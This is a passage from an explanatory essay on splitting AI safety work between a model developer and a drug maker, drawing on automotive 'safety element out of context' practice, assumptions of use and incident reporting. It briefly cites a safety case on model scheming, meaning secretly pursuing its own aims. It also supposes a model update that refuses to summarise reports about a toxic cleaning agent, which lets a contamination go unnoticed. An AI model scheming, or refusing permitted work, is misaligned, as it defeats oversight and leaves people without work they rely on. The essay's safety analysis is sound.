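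If the company scaled its work to how each output is used, the three root-cause rows would be the most demanding. It could also drop some tests of the summaries, provided investigators always read the original reports as well. Scaling the work to how far the company had changed the model would misdirect much of the effort, because the fine-tuned summary would then need more testing than the prompted root cause.

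Those who want the developer to carry most duties would expand the second column. The developer might have to test typical fine-tuned versions itself, limit what customers may train on, and monitor how they use the model. It would still need the drug maker's help to find out whether a worn seal or a dirty lens caused a fault.

In Europe, the draft Annex 22 would keep generative models out of critical decisions, which would remove the three root-cause rows. The summaries would probably remain, although an inspector might call them critical too if investigators relied on them to decide what happened to a batch.

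### A part built for an unknown system

The table divides the work but does not ensure that the developer's tests apply to the drug maker's system. Car makers face a similar problem when they buy a chip or software from a supplier that does not know which car it will go into. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, the supplier can develop such a part as a "safety element out of context".

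The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association, explains how this works for software. The supplier assumes which safety requirements the part must meet, develops it to meet them and sets out the evidence in a safety case. It also lists its "assumptions of use", the conditions the buyer must fulfil for the evidence to apply. The buyer receives a safety manual that describes both and explains how to integrate the part.

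The buyer, called the integrator, then compares the assumed requirements with those of its own vehicle and makes sure that every assumption of use is true. If something does not match, the integrator must add safety measures or choose another part. It must also follow the manual or justify any departure from it. The chip maker Microchip likewise requires integrators to verify and fulfil all of its assumptions. ZVEI makes the integrator responsible for making sure the part and the rest of the software are safe together.

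A general-purpose part usually contains some functions that the buyer does not need. The standard accepts these if the integrator can ensure that they stay inactive, for instance by checking that its software calls only the necessary functions. The drug maker cannot delete a model's ability to recommend releasing a batch, but it can block requests for such recommendations and reject answers that contain them.

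ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012) says that the car industry's standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions and does not address a system's nominal performance, meaning how well it does its job when nothing is broken. A language model that names the wrong cause may be working exactly as its developer built it, so a safety manual for a model would need to state error rates as well as describe faults.

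In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer's existing safety case could play this role. They invented a robot maker, RobotCorp, that wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had argued in a published safety case that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims.

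RobotCorp could not rely on the safety case. It covered only use inside Google, where the developer could assume that its own oversight was in place. Barrett and colleagues defined "severe harm" as more than $1 billion of damage, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Some objections to the case were also unresolved. RobotCorp is fictional and the trial covered one hazard, but a real customer would face the same mismatches. Barrett and colleagues report that developers of the most advanced models do not supply safety cases for customers to build on. They ask developers to do so, and to state their assumptions of use as suppliers in other safety-critical industries do.

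### Three draft assumptions

A developer might write the following assumptions of use for a model that summarises deviation reports:

1. Version: the deployer uses only the version named in the manual, with unchanged weights, and sends it no more than 50,000 tokens at a time.
2. Inputs: the model reads only deviation reports and procedures that the deployer's own staff wrote in English.
3. Review: before anyone relies on a summary, a trained investigator compares it with the original reports and finds at least 90% of its errors.

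To be useful, an assumption should be precise enough for two auditors to agree on whether a system meets it. The deployer should also be able to tell when the assumption stops being true.

The version assumption passes this test. Software can count tokens and record the version name. A company that runs open weights can compare checksums. A company that uses a hosted model has to trust the developer's records, but it is clear what those records should show.

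The input assumption is imprecise. Investigators often have to read suppliers' letters responding to complaints, and two auditors might disagree about whether a staff report that quotes one meets the assumption. The developer could solve this by requiring the deployer to mark all outside text. A harder problem is that the developer's test results apply only to reports similar to those it tested. An integrator can measure temperature to check that a chip is within its maker's stated range, but there is no comparable scale for how unusual a deviation report is.

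In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose connecting the parts of an AI agent through contracts. Each part guarantees something with a stated probability if its assumptions hold. The researchers acknowledge that engineers already tend to state assumptions informally when computers control physical equipment, and that adding a language model makes this worse. They also say that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, and they leave open how a contract should adapt when conditions drift.

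This approach can still help show how much overall accuracy a developer's evidence supports. Suppose the version assumption holds for 99% of requests and the input assumption for 95%. Both then hold for at least 94% of requests (100% − 1% − 5%), even if they never fail together. If the developer has shown that 98% of summaries are accurate under these conditions, its evidence supports an overall accuracy of at least 92% (0.94 × 0.98). Summaries produced when either assumption fails may also be accurate, but the drug maker would have to show that itself.

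The deployer can only estimate the detection rate in the review assumption by planting errors, and investigators may miss more of the real ones. The assumption also lets the developer shift responsibility to the deployer, because even a very poor model would satisfy the developer's safety case if the developer could assume that investigators find every error. Google DeepMind's safety case relied on Google's oversight in a similar way. The developer should therefore state the model's error rate before review, and the deployer should measure how well its investigators find errors.

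Assumptions about versions, permissions, input length and the origin of documents can thus be precise enough to put in a contract. For the content of documents, a shared test would work better than a description. A safety manual for a car part can already include checks that the integrator must carry out. Similarly, a model developer could supply 200 sample reports with a scoring method, and state that the developer's own results do not apply to any system that scores below a set mark. The drug maker would add its own reports, because a system could do well on the samples and still fail on the company's unusual cases.

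### Duties that fall between the parties

Even with a safety manual, the developer and the drug maker might not tell each other about errors. Suppose the drug maker discovers that the model skips the last row of long tables. Other customers probably have the same problem, but the drug maker may have no duty to report it, and the developer may have no duty to warn them. The laws on advanced models require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but a skipped row would rarely count as one. The FDA's list of topics for a cloud service agreement does not include notice of incidents, though the draft Annex 11 would have contracts cover incident reports.

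The drug maker and the developer could agree to notify each other of model faults within a fixed time. Deviation reports are confidential, so the drug maker would replace the product names and figures, check that the error still occurs and send the altered example. The developer would confirm the fault and warn everyone who uses that version of the model.

An incident report should also cover the people involved. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that such reports should record "who decided, not only what the model did". At the drug maker, the report would name who chose the model version, who approved the prompt and who cleared the proposed cause. It should also state how much time and evidence the reviewer had when clearing the cause. Otherwise, the company could blame the reviewer for missing an error that its own five-minute limit had made almost impossible to find.

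An inspector may ask about a batch years after the developer has retired the model that helped investigate it, when neither company can run the model again. The drug maker should therefore keep the prompt, retrieved passages, settings, version name, output and reviewer's reasons. Where the model helps identify root causes, the drug maker could also pay the developer to keep a working copy of it for as long as the batch records must be kept.

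Some harms appear only when parts that work separately are combined. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built a system around a small language model with separate checks on requests, retrieved documents and answers. When they kept the checks but stopped passing the retrieved evidence to the final one, the system's accuracy in deciding whether to release an answer fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. The result comes from one system that answers single questions, but a supplier that tested only its own check could have missed the problem.

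The drug maker could have a similar failure if the developer made a new version of the model more cautious about poisons. The model might refuse to summarise old reports about a toxic cleaning agent, and the company's software might treat the missing summary as a sign of no earlier deviations. The investigator would then overlook a recurring contamination. The developer would have tested the refusals, and the company would have tested its software with the previous version, so both could show that their own part worked.

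The drug maker is responsible for the complete system, so it should test the whole chain after each update, including how it handles refusals, empty searches and outdated procedures. The developer can make this much easier by marking every refusal with a code that software can recognise. The drug maker's system could then stop and alert the investigator that the reports had not been read.
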